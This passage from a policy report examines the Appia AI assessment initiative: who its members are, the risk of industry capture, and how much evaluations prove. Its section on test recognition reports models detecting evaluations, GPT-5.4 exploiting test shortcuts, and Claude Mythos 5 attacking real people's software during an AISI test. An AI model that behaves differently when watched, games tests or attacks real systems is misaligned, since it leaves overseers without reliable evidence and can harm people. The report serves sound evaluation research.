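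| Industrial users | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Better evidence about what they buy, and an accepted way to vouch for what they sell | Strict ones for suppliers and lighter ones for themselves |
| Assessors and governance vendors | Naaia, Nemko | More demand for their services | Criteria that call for expert help |
| Insurance business | Armilla AI | Information for pricing risk | Measured results that help predict losses |

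The suppliers emphasised consistency in their launch statements. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft hoped for evidence more consistent "across organizations and jurisdictions", and Mark Hambleton of Arm said Appia could reduce fragmentation. A company that sells one model in dozens of countries would save a great deal if customers and regulators accepted the same report.

OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Appia could turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into specifications. According to Appia's FAQ, however, the criteria come from international standards and existing obligations. Frontier practices come mainly from the leading developers, so OpenAI would be helping to turn its own and its competitors' methods into the criteria for assessing their systems. That might produce good tests, because these companies have the most experience with the most capable models, but it would also favour criteria they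 can already meet.

The industrial companies are customers of the model makers and also sell their own AI products. Ericsson's Per Beming wanted a practical way to demonstrate conformity for mobile infrastructure. Markus Reigl of Siemens said Appia would let the company use global standards and complement its own specifications for industrial AI. Mastercard's Andrew Reiskind spoke of "measurable, real-world outcomes", a more demanding aim than good documentation. Mitsubishi Electric and Schneider Electric gave more general support, and the Linux Foundation published no statement from Omron.

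Customers pay companies that sell assessment and governance services to solve the problem of fragmentation. Nathalie Beslay of Naaia described the company's purpose as "making compliance operational, and trust scalable". On launch day, Nemko Digital was already urging clients to begin preparing. Both companies benefit if many organisations need an assessment, whether or not the assessments prevent harm.

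Armilla's position is a little different, because insurers lose money when a system that looked safe fails. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said that neutral, open governance allows the whole market to rely on the evidence. Armilla probably has a stronger commercial reason than most members to want criteria that predict failures, but it has only one vote.

### Who was missing

The June list did not include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia or any Chinese AI developer. The two Asian members, Mitsubishi Electric and Omron, are Japanese. None of the 13 members is a university, trade union, consumer group or public authority.

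There is no public evidence that the missing companies oppose Appia, and several of them work with the Linux Foundation elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, with support from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Chinese company Alibaba joined in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members, Gaining Major Financial Services Players* (2026). By then the project had 247 member organisations. It supports shared software that developers can use straight away, so it can attract members more easily than Appia, whose specifications are still in draft.

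The absences could limit the reuse of evidence. A retailer whose assistant runs on an Anthropic model would get Appia evidence about the model only if Anthropic, or someone else with enough access, arranged an assessment. Anthropic could do this without becoming a member, since the specifications will be public. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so outside assessors could test those models without the developers' help, although they might still lack information about the training data.

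The only later member publicly known by early December was OPAQUE, which announced on 16 July that it had joined. It sells technology for running AI on protected hardware and helped develop TRACE. OPAQUE argues that companies buying AI have no standard way to verify how a model behaved without trusting the cloud provider. This gap is real, but a criterion requiring hardware-backed records would also create demand for OPAQUE's products.

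### The objection that companies are marking their own homework

Companies are helping to write the criteria they will be assessed against, so they have an incentive to make those criteria easy to meet. They could do this without breaking any rules. In the recruitment example, a vendor could sincerely argue for the lenient rule, which fails a tool only when the whole confidence interval lies below 0.8, and the published criterion would still include the respectable figure of 0.8.

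Members would not normally have to pay for harm caused by a weak criterion either, because JDF's contracts disclaim members' liability and place the entire risk of using a specification on the user.

Companies can face antitrust liability for how they try to influence a standard. In 1980, members of the US National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Many state and local governments adopted this code as law. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel conduit producer was not immune from antitrust liability for this.

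The closest comparison in AI is JTC 21, the committee writing harmonised standards for the AI Act. It does not publish a list of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to reconstruct one by looking for people who said online, often on LinkedIn, that they took part. The researchers also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. They found 143 participants:

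| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the consultants to the corporate representatives to get 55%. Kroet (2025) reported this figure in the Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. The consultants' clients are often unknown, and if none of the consultants represented a company's interests, the corporate share would be 38%.

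People who mention their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention it than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it already had a view on the matter when it began counting. But the European Commission gave its conclusion some support by acknowledging that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so neither side could have checked the numbers against an official list.

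The interviews, though several are anonymous, give some evidence of who changed the text, which a headcount cannot. One expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same position, then realising that they all had the same line manager. A multinational can do this by joining the national standards body in each country where it has a branch. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that companies with an existing internal policy have a less visible advantage, because drafting often starts with an empty page and they can submit their policy as the first text.

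The scholars Yeung and Shaw raise similar concerns in research described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests and weaken protection for the people affected. They want the Commission to take charge of standards for digital products that cause significant political disagreement, using its existing power to write "common specifications". They use JTC 21 as an example.

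None of this shows that Appia's members have weakened a criterion, since they had not published one. JDF's rules would make some of these tactics harder. With one vote per company, the steel makers could not have won by enrolling extra employees, and the seven colleagues would have shared one vote. Appia also names its members, unlike JTC 21. But whoever writes the first draft would still have an advantage, and it may be greater in Appia, where OpenAI has said it hopes to turn existing company practices into specifications.

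### Do the replies hold up?

Appia's supporters can answer that rivals will stop each other from skewing the specifications. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* makes a version of this argument, saying that any large vendor acting alone would probably have produced a self-interested framework and that a neutral venue avoids this. The argument is strong where members' interests conflict. Siemens, for example, has good reason to demand thorough tests of the models it buys, and Google would object to a criterion that only OpenAI's models could pass.

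Neutral governance works less well where members agree. Nearly all of them would benefit from cheap assessments that put responsibility on someone else in the supply chain. Neutrality between Google and Microsoft does not make the process neutral between vendors and job applicants. An applicant whom a CV tool rejects unfairly is not a customer of any founder and has no vote.

Another reply is that companies have the necessary technical knowledge. The Commission defended industry's large role in JTC 21 partly on these grounds. Model makers know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as which safeguards tend to fail and which tests were in a model's training data. A criterion written without their help could be impossible to apply.

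But they are not the only experts. OpenAI itself reports that tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. Expertise also doesn't settle every question in a specification. An engineer can estimate how often a hiring tool will wrongly reject applicants from one group. But deciding how often is acceptable means weighing those applicants' interests against the employer's, and the company the engineer works for has a stake in that decision.

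Free publication is a stronger safeguard than it may seem, because anyone will be able to read Appia's specifications, calculate what a threshold allows and publicise a bad one. Many standards bodies charge for their documents. The ratio test for the CV tool takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so a journalist or researcher could do it the day the text appeared.

But by then the members would have approved the text, and companies might already be building their products around it. Critics would have more influence if they could see the drafts and the members' reasons for rejecting alternatives. JTC 21 is secretive about its members, but it has outside supervision. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered to observe the committee's work, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on how they were including smaller companies and civil society.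 The Commission also reviews finished standards, and member states or the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is published in the Official Journal. No public authority is known to have a similar role in Appia.

The planned advisory board of people from academia, government and civil society is supposed to add some of the missing perspectives. As of early December, no public record showed whether the board existed, who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

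JDF's standard contracts do not provide for such a board. The steering committee could create one under its power to adopt policies, but could presumably change or abolish it the same way. Unless Appia's charter differs from the standard version, the board could advise against a specification but not stop it.

Even without a veto, a board could have some influence if it saw drafts early, published its advice and received a written answer to each objection. But if the steering committee chose the board's members, it could leave out its most persistent critics. Some members would also need payment. OpenAI takes part in at least eight other standards and industry bodies, while a small civil rights group may have one person following AI policy, who cannot spend two days a week on draft criteria without pay.

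Civil society groups can apply to join without waiting for the board, because the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) accepts applications from any organisation with a direct interest. Individuals cannot become members, but a working group can invite them as experts, according to JDF's FAQ. These routes offer access but little power. An organisation that joined as a contributor could argue against the lenient rule for the CV tool, but it would have no vote if the working group failed to reach consensus. General membership would give it a vote, possibly for a fee.

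OpenAI's Esther Tetruashvily has said that credibility depends on neutral governance and participation. The Foundation could publish its charter, its list of steering members and the membership of each working group without revealing any trade secrets. This would make it much easier to judge whether Appia meets that test.

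## How much can an assessment prove about an AI system?

Balanced membership would make Appia's criteria fairer, but assessors applying them might still learn less about a system than its customers want to know. A company can call its product "independently assessed" after someone has reviewed its procedures, read its documents or tested the product itself, and these checks support quite different conclusions.

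### Procedures, documents and behaviour

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool requires its staff to test every new version for bias before release. An assessor can check whether they do by interviewing them and looking at dated records. The check also gives some evidence about versions the vendor hasn't built yet, because a company that has tested every version so far will probably test the next one. But the staff may follow the rule and still use a poor test.

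A document check compares the vendor's file with a list of what it should contain, such as the tool's purpose, the origin of its training data and its test results. Missing items are easy to spot, and two assessors will usually agree about them. But a complete file can still describe a bad tool, or describe a tool inaccurately. To find out whether the file describes the training data correctly, the assessor would have to look at some of the data.

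A behavioural test shows what the tool does. The assessor might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year career break. If the tool consistently gives the CV with the break a lower score, the vendor can hardly claim that its procedures prevent this. However, the result holds only for the conditions of the test. It also doesn't reveal the cause, which may lie in the training data, or whether the vendor will fix the problem.

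An assessor who wants to know whether the tool is safe to use therefore needs all three kinds of evidence and has to renew them. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Its white paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends assessment throughout an AI system's life and describes it as most critical at the level of the whole system. For the CV tool, that means testing the finished product again when it changes, which costs far more than reading the vendor's file once a year.

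### A trial of third-party assurance

There is little evidence about how well outside assessments of this kind work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers designed a method that examines both how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out. They call these "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality, and do not claim to show that a good process causes a good result.

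Their method has four instruments:

- A responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage, from the decision to use AI to the monitoring of the finished system.
- An interview protocol contains questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the people the system affects.
- A maturity matrix grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome.
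- A report template gives the whole system one of four ratings. One of them states that the assessors did not have enough access to judge.

The researchers tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The researchers interviewed four of the employees who had worked on it. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. For this system, they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. They also gave a ten-minute presentation of the method to six experts from finance, the car industry and a nonprofit organisation, and asked for their opinions.

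The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model would have missed. A leader on the document project said the business had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence the tool was feasible. Its designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge of the early decisions was lost.

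The trial was a limited test of the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the examination of outcomes. They had also used the document tool to design the maturity matrix, so only the housing tool was a new case. They did not interview anyone who needed housing. They describe their evidence as exploratory. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

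Some of the experts' doubts would also apply to Appia. One expert thought the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three wanted changes for companies that build on another company's model, such as a separate role for integrators. Appia's typology should provide that role. Another expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Demands from customers or insurers might change that, but a vendor that agrees only because a customer insists may reveal as little as it can.

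### What one passed test is worth

Suppose an assessor asks the retailer's assistant to refund a stranger's order, and it refuses. At the usual 95% confidence level, that single result rules out only failure rates above 95%. If the assistant refuses 299 attempts in a row, the assessor can conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 consecutive refusals. These calculations assume that the attempts are a random sample of those the assistant will face in use, but real fraudsters will look for the ones that work.

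*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an assessment can miss when it gives a model a single try. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built each group of four questions from one original question, gave all the questions to 18 models, and scored the answers in several ways.

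| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeated tries and all the related questions | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The five models could answer the questions, but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. An assessor who tried each question once would have seen only the higher of the two figures.

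The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results don't give an error rate for a tool that reads plain-text CVs. They also don't cover agents that work through many steps, where inconsistency can do more damage. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it has an 89% chance of completing four steps without a mistake, but a 5% chance of completing 100.

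*EarthRecord* (2026), another benchmark, found the same weakness on specialised work. It reports three runs of each model on 226 questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in every run on 193 questions and in only some runs on 13. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model on this test, was right in every run on 93 and in only some runs on 83. So whether Haiku passed in a given run was partly luck for more than a third of the questions.

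An Appia criterion could deal with much of this by stating how many times the assessor must repeat each test, how many runs must succeed and whether the test must include reworded versions. The report would need to give the counts as well as the verdict. A small vendor may struggle to pay for enough runs, as with the sample of job applications in the bias example.

### When a model recognises the test

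Repeating a test won't help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects one. A kettle heats water the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but the text given to a language model may reveal that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being examined, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

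The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

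One of the institute's figures concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This does not mean that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently, in all of those runs.

Anthropic's own measurement comes closer to that question. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores how much awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the readings connected such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether these choices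 made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. An assessor can't correct the score for test awareness without that estimate.

Research has not established how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. If recognising the test directly caused that difference, and the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, an assessor would measure an unsafe rate of about 25% for a model whose rate in ordinary use was 39%. But the difference may have another cause. For example, the most obviously dangerous scenes may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model concluded that it was in a simulation and reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be correct, but poured it anyway.

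The studies reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also disagree about whether models behave differently when they write about being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on open-weight models' behaviour in benchmarks. Other researchers found that such reasoning reduced covert misbehaviour, so part of the apparent benefit of safety training may come from the model recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A criterion that only required an assessor to "check for test awareness" would not specify which kind to check for.

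Bad behaviour in a test is often better evidence than good behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the scene is simulated. An assessor who followed this advice would fail a model that misbehaved in a test, but could not be as confident about one that behaved well.

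### OpenAI's playbook for assessors

The practices that OpenAI hopes to turn into Appia specifications include those in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it published about three weeks before Appia's launch. The playbook asks assessors to disclose:

- the claim they are testing, such as what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack or how it compares with another model;
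- the tasks in the test;
- the exact system, including its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and "harness", the software that lets a model carry out a task;
- the budget, including time, cost, number of attempts and amount of text the model could process;
- the elicitation methods, meaning how they tried to draw out the model's abilities;
- the checks they made for anything that could invalidate the result.

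These details can change the conclusion. When AISI raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A test that stopped at the lower budget would have understated how dangerous the model was. OpenAI therefore recommends that assessors describe such a result as a lower bound.

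Scores can also be too high. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test. With those successes excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The list of checks also includes whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave GPT-5.5 questions with hints that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove the ability being tested. The model still answered almost everything correctly, showing little sign of underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a safety test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in versions without the hints. Apollo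 Research (2026) warns that such awareness weakens the evidence from evaluations and will become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. An assessor needs access to the model's reasoning to look for this awareness. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo that access since GPT-5, but a small assessor hired by a retailer would probably not get it.

The playbook serves OpenAI's interests in at least one way, by asking assessors of the company's models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable for models that people use through Codex, but a general Appia criterion would have to leave the choice of harness open.

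### Which criteria could Appia write now?

Other organisations are also trying to settle good practice. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is intended for third-party evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how those developers approach outside assessment. They present it as a supplement to their own work, suitable "in appropriate contexts", which is a more modest role than many customers might expect.

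The table sorts some possible criteria by whether Appia's members could write a stable version now. The judgements are inferences from the evidence above.

| Possible criterion | Ready now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State the model version, settings, tools and safeguards | Yes | These are facts that an assessor can record |
| Report the budget, the number of attempts and all the results | Yes | Another assessor can compare the report with the logs |
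| Refuse a set share of improper requests | Partly | Refusals are easy to count, but attackers will invent new requests |
| Check for shortcuts and report how many results they affected | Partly | Reviewers can look for them but may disagree about what counts |
| Prove that the test drew out the model's full ability | No | OpenAI itself calls elicitation an open research area |
| Prove that the model behaves the same when it does not detect a test | No | Studies disagree about the effect, and no method has general acceptance |
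| Prove that a model will not pursue harmful aims | No | OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves this kind of evaluation unresolved |

Much of what an employer needs to know about the CV tool falls in the upper rows, because the tool does one job and an assessor can count its errors. The lower rows matter most for the advanced models that OpenAI has in mind. An Appia specification could still require the assessor of such a model to describe what they tried and what remained uncertain, but it should not treat that description as a pass.

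### Box-ticking and outdated criteria

Critics of fixed criteria expect companies to do little more than satisfy them. Kim and colleagues worry that their own method could let organisations engage in "performative compliance". For instance, if a criterion required reviewers to look for shortcuts in test results, a developer could have someone skim ten transcripts out of 10,000. This would meet the criterion, but a check like that might have left the 13-hour estimate for GPT-5.4 in place.

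Criteria for AI also go out of date unusually fast. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking a question and grading the answer. Anyone writing a specification then would have had no reason to mention the harness or the budget. Kelly and colleagues chose the original coffee-mug questions in May and June 2026 because at least one model had failed each of them, but by November the best models were getting nearly all the questions right on a single try. The earlier group included some weaker models, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Still, a pass mark of 95% on a single try would no longer distinguish between the top five models.

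If Appia's public specifications contained the test questions, developers could train their models on them. The usual solution is to publish the method and keep most of the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues, for example, released only about a fifth of theirs. If Appia did this, someone would have to write, store and replace the secret questions, and it should not be the companies under assessment.

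The best argument for a shared minimum is that it makes missing evidence visible. Without one, a developer can advertise a 99% success rate and leave out that it counted the best of ten tries. If every report has a line for the number of tries, a customer will notice when it is blank. Similarly, when a company withholds its records, assessors using the Carnegie Mellon method give a rating for inadequate access and report that they could not judge the system. Several people in that study described their organisations' current standards as private, improvised or particular to one project, so even a crude common list would be an improvement for them.

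Organisations can also revise a shared method while keeping old and new results comparable. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup. Appia could do the same, but a revision would be expensive if hundreds of downstream companies relied on results from the old version. Appia's procedure may also be too slow, because a new way of cheating a test can spread in less than JDF's 30-day patent period.

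The case for shared criteria is therefore convincing for disclosure rules, which will age slowly, but much weaker for pass marks on advanced models. Appia's members could use its two layers to treat these differently, keeping the duty to report versions, budgets, attempts and failures in Requirements and Guidance, and putting test methods in Assessment Enablement with an early review date. A certificate could then state which edition of the method the assessor used, so that a customer reading it a year later would know to ask whether the test still worked.

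## How does Appia differ from other schemes for checking AI?

Companies that want an outside check on their AI don't have to wait for Appia. They can get a certificate for how they manage AI, test a system with free software from Singapore, or pay for a certificate for a particular AI agent. Government institutes also test some of the most advanced models. The table shows how these options compared with Appia in early December 2026.

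| Scheme | What is examined | Who writes the criteria | Who does the checking | What is usable now | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | National standards bodies, through ISO and IEC | A certification body, usually an accredited one | The standard and certification | The management system meets the standard, within a stated scope |
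| AI Verify | A model or application, and the company's procedures | A Singapore government agency and a foundation it set up | The company itself, or a tester it hires | A testing framework and free software | There is no pass, only a report of results |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | A private company, with outside advisers | An auditor approved by that company, which also runs the technical tests | The standard and certification | The agent and its controls meet the standard |
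| US and UK government institutes | Mainly advanced models and their safeguards | The institutes | Their own staff, sometimes with outside help | Tests of selected models | There is no pass, only findings |
| Appia | Models, systems, applications and processes | Appia's members | Undecided | No specification known to be public | The thing assessed meets the stated criteria |

### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

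ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025), a brochure for companies considering certification, describes the standard as a framework for meeting laws, not a replacement for them. Auditors read records, interview staff and check whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

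The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies. Customers can learn from the certificate that AWS manages the service systematically, but not how often any of the models gives a wrong answer.

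ISO/IEC 42001 already has a requirement that could stop vendors from skipping inconvenient Appia modules without saying so. An organisation seeking certification must write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies omitting any on the standard's own list. The auditor reviews this statement.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) also published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. AWS had received its certificate eight months earlier, so certification began before these rules were ready. The same could happen with Appia if assessors start selling checks against its specifications before anyone has decided what an assessor needs to know.

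Public figures on the use of ISO/IEC 42001 are limited. *ISO Survey 2025* included the standard for the first time, but the announcement gives no separate figure for it. The survey, from Global ACI, the successor to the International Accreditation Forum, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates for management systems at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of these are for three older standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so cover ISO/IEC 42001 and all the other standards in the survey.

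### AI Verify: a toolkit without a pass mark

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify, a testing framework, in 2022 and released its software as open source the following year. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. The software tests a company's model on some of them. For the others, the company answers questions about its procedures and provides supporting evidence. The results go into a report that the company can show to customers.

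AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe. If the vendor of the CV-screening tool used AI Verify to compare selection rates, the report could show the ratio of 0.70 from the earlier example, but the employer would have to decide whether that ratio was acceptable. An Appia criterion could either set a limit or require the employer to state one before the test. Either approach would make it harder to choose a convenient limit after seeing the result.

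The original software was designed for models that classify or predict from tables and images. The AI Verify Foundation, which the agency set up to develop the tools, added a separate toolkit, Moonshot, for language models. In 2025 the foundation also ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, so the approach isn't limited to self-testing.

Google and Microsoft, two of Appia's founders, were also among the first leading members of the AI Verify Foundation, which has a free and public set of AI tests. Appia's specifications will be free too. Companies using AI Verify have a lot of freedom in choosing tests and interpreting the results, which makes their reports hard to compare. Appia would differ if it specified which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

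### AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

Of the existing schemes, AIUC-1 is the closest to what many people might expect from Appia. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards and certification company BSI, describes a combination of "adversarial testing with structured audit". BSI audits the customer's policies, processes and operational controls.

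Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also undergo testing with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. By the arithmetic used for the refund tests, if 3,000 of these prompts in a row failed to make the agent misbehave, that would suggest that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attacks succeed. This result would be much better evidence than a written policy against misbehaviour, although a new kind of attack could still work.

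Sensiba calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents. Sensiba sells the audits, so its claim deserves some caution, but the scheme does examine both an agent's behaviour and the organisation behind it. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which should help it keep up with new attacks but also means customers need to know which edition a certificate refers to.

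The AIUC-1 scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data are in scope. Appia's planned typology could make such certificates easier to compare.

The vendor also chooses its auditor, which gives audit firms a reason not to seem too strict. Companies also choose their certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001, but an outside accreditation body can check those certifiers. AIUC itself approves the auditors for its scheme, writes the standard and carries out the technical testing. As an insurer, it should want to avoid certifying AI agents that will cause expensive claims, but it also needs vendors to keep buying certificates.

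In *Schellman CEO*, an article about the independent assessments in a White House accord on AI, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation became the expected answer. The question is still fair for AIUC and anyone who builds a scheme on Appia. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the British government considered how to support the quality of outside assessment, but that government has since left office.

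AIUC-1 has gained the support of the AICPA, the American accountants' body responsible for SOC 2 reports, which formed a partnership with AIUC in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership could bring AIUC some of the software companies that already buy SOC 2 reports, and Appia's members would like to reach those companies too.

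Companies are already using the AIUC-1 certificate in their marketing. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, said on 18 November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence of how common the certificates are. Sensiba reports that the consortium behind AIUC-1 includes more than 250 security leaders, but they can support the standard without getting a product certified.

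AIUC-1 also complicates Armilla AI's hopes for Appia, because Armilla and the company behind AIUC-1 both work in AI insurance but support different criteria. If insurers asked for different certificates, a vendor might have to pay for two assessments of the same agent.

### Government institutes: findings without a certificate

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, mainly test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a government may know things that a private assessor does not. Developers generally give them access voluntarily. Both bodies can report serious problems, as AISI did after testing Claude Mythos 5, but they don't certify models as safe.

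An employer choosing a CV tool would get little help from these institutes. An institute might have tested whether the underlying language model can break into computers, but not whether the finished tool treats applicants fairly. The institutes' findings are more useful to the model's maker, which can improve the safeguards before release, and to governments deciding how to respond.

OpenAI says it helped found Appia partly because societies need institutions with the technical and governance capacity to evaluate increasingly capable systems. CAISI and AISI are much closer to that description than Appia is. Appia would write criteria that such institutions could use, but it has not said that it will employ evaluators or run tests itself. OpenAI's argument therefore supports having both Appia and institutions like CAISI and AISI.

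### Industry groups with similar names and members

Several industry groups are easy to confuse with Appia, partly because the same companies belong to more than one of them.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which had 305 members by October 2026, looks after protocols and tools for building agents. One of these, the Model Context Protocol, gives AI systems a common way to connect to other software. The retailer's customer-service assistant could use it to reach the tool that issues refunds. An Appia specification might cover questions such as whether the assistant issues refunds only to the right people, which using the protocol would not show.

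The Open Secure AI Alliance works on security and had moved to the Linux Foundation by September 2026. Appia's subject is broader than security. For example, a CV-screening tool could be very hard to hack and still discriminate against applicants.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which TII named as the host of TRACE, is part of a different standards organisation, OASIS Open. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped found the coalition in 2024. It initially planned to produce a list of security risks and controls, and a scorecard for companies to check their readiness. That comes close to assessable criteria, so Appia could easily duplicate this work if it writes a security module from scratch.

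The AI Trust and Security Consortium has the aim most similar to Appia's. The software company Trust3 AI announced it in *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) on 11 August, less than two months after Appia, and called it an "independent, peer-governed standards initiative" for companies' use of AI. Because the announcement came from a single company, buyers have reason to find out who controls the consortium before they rely on its independence.

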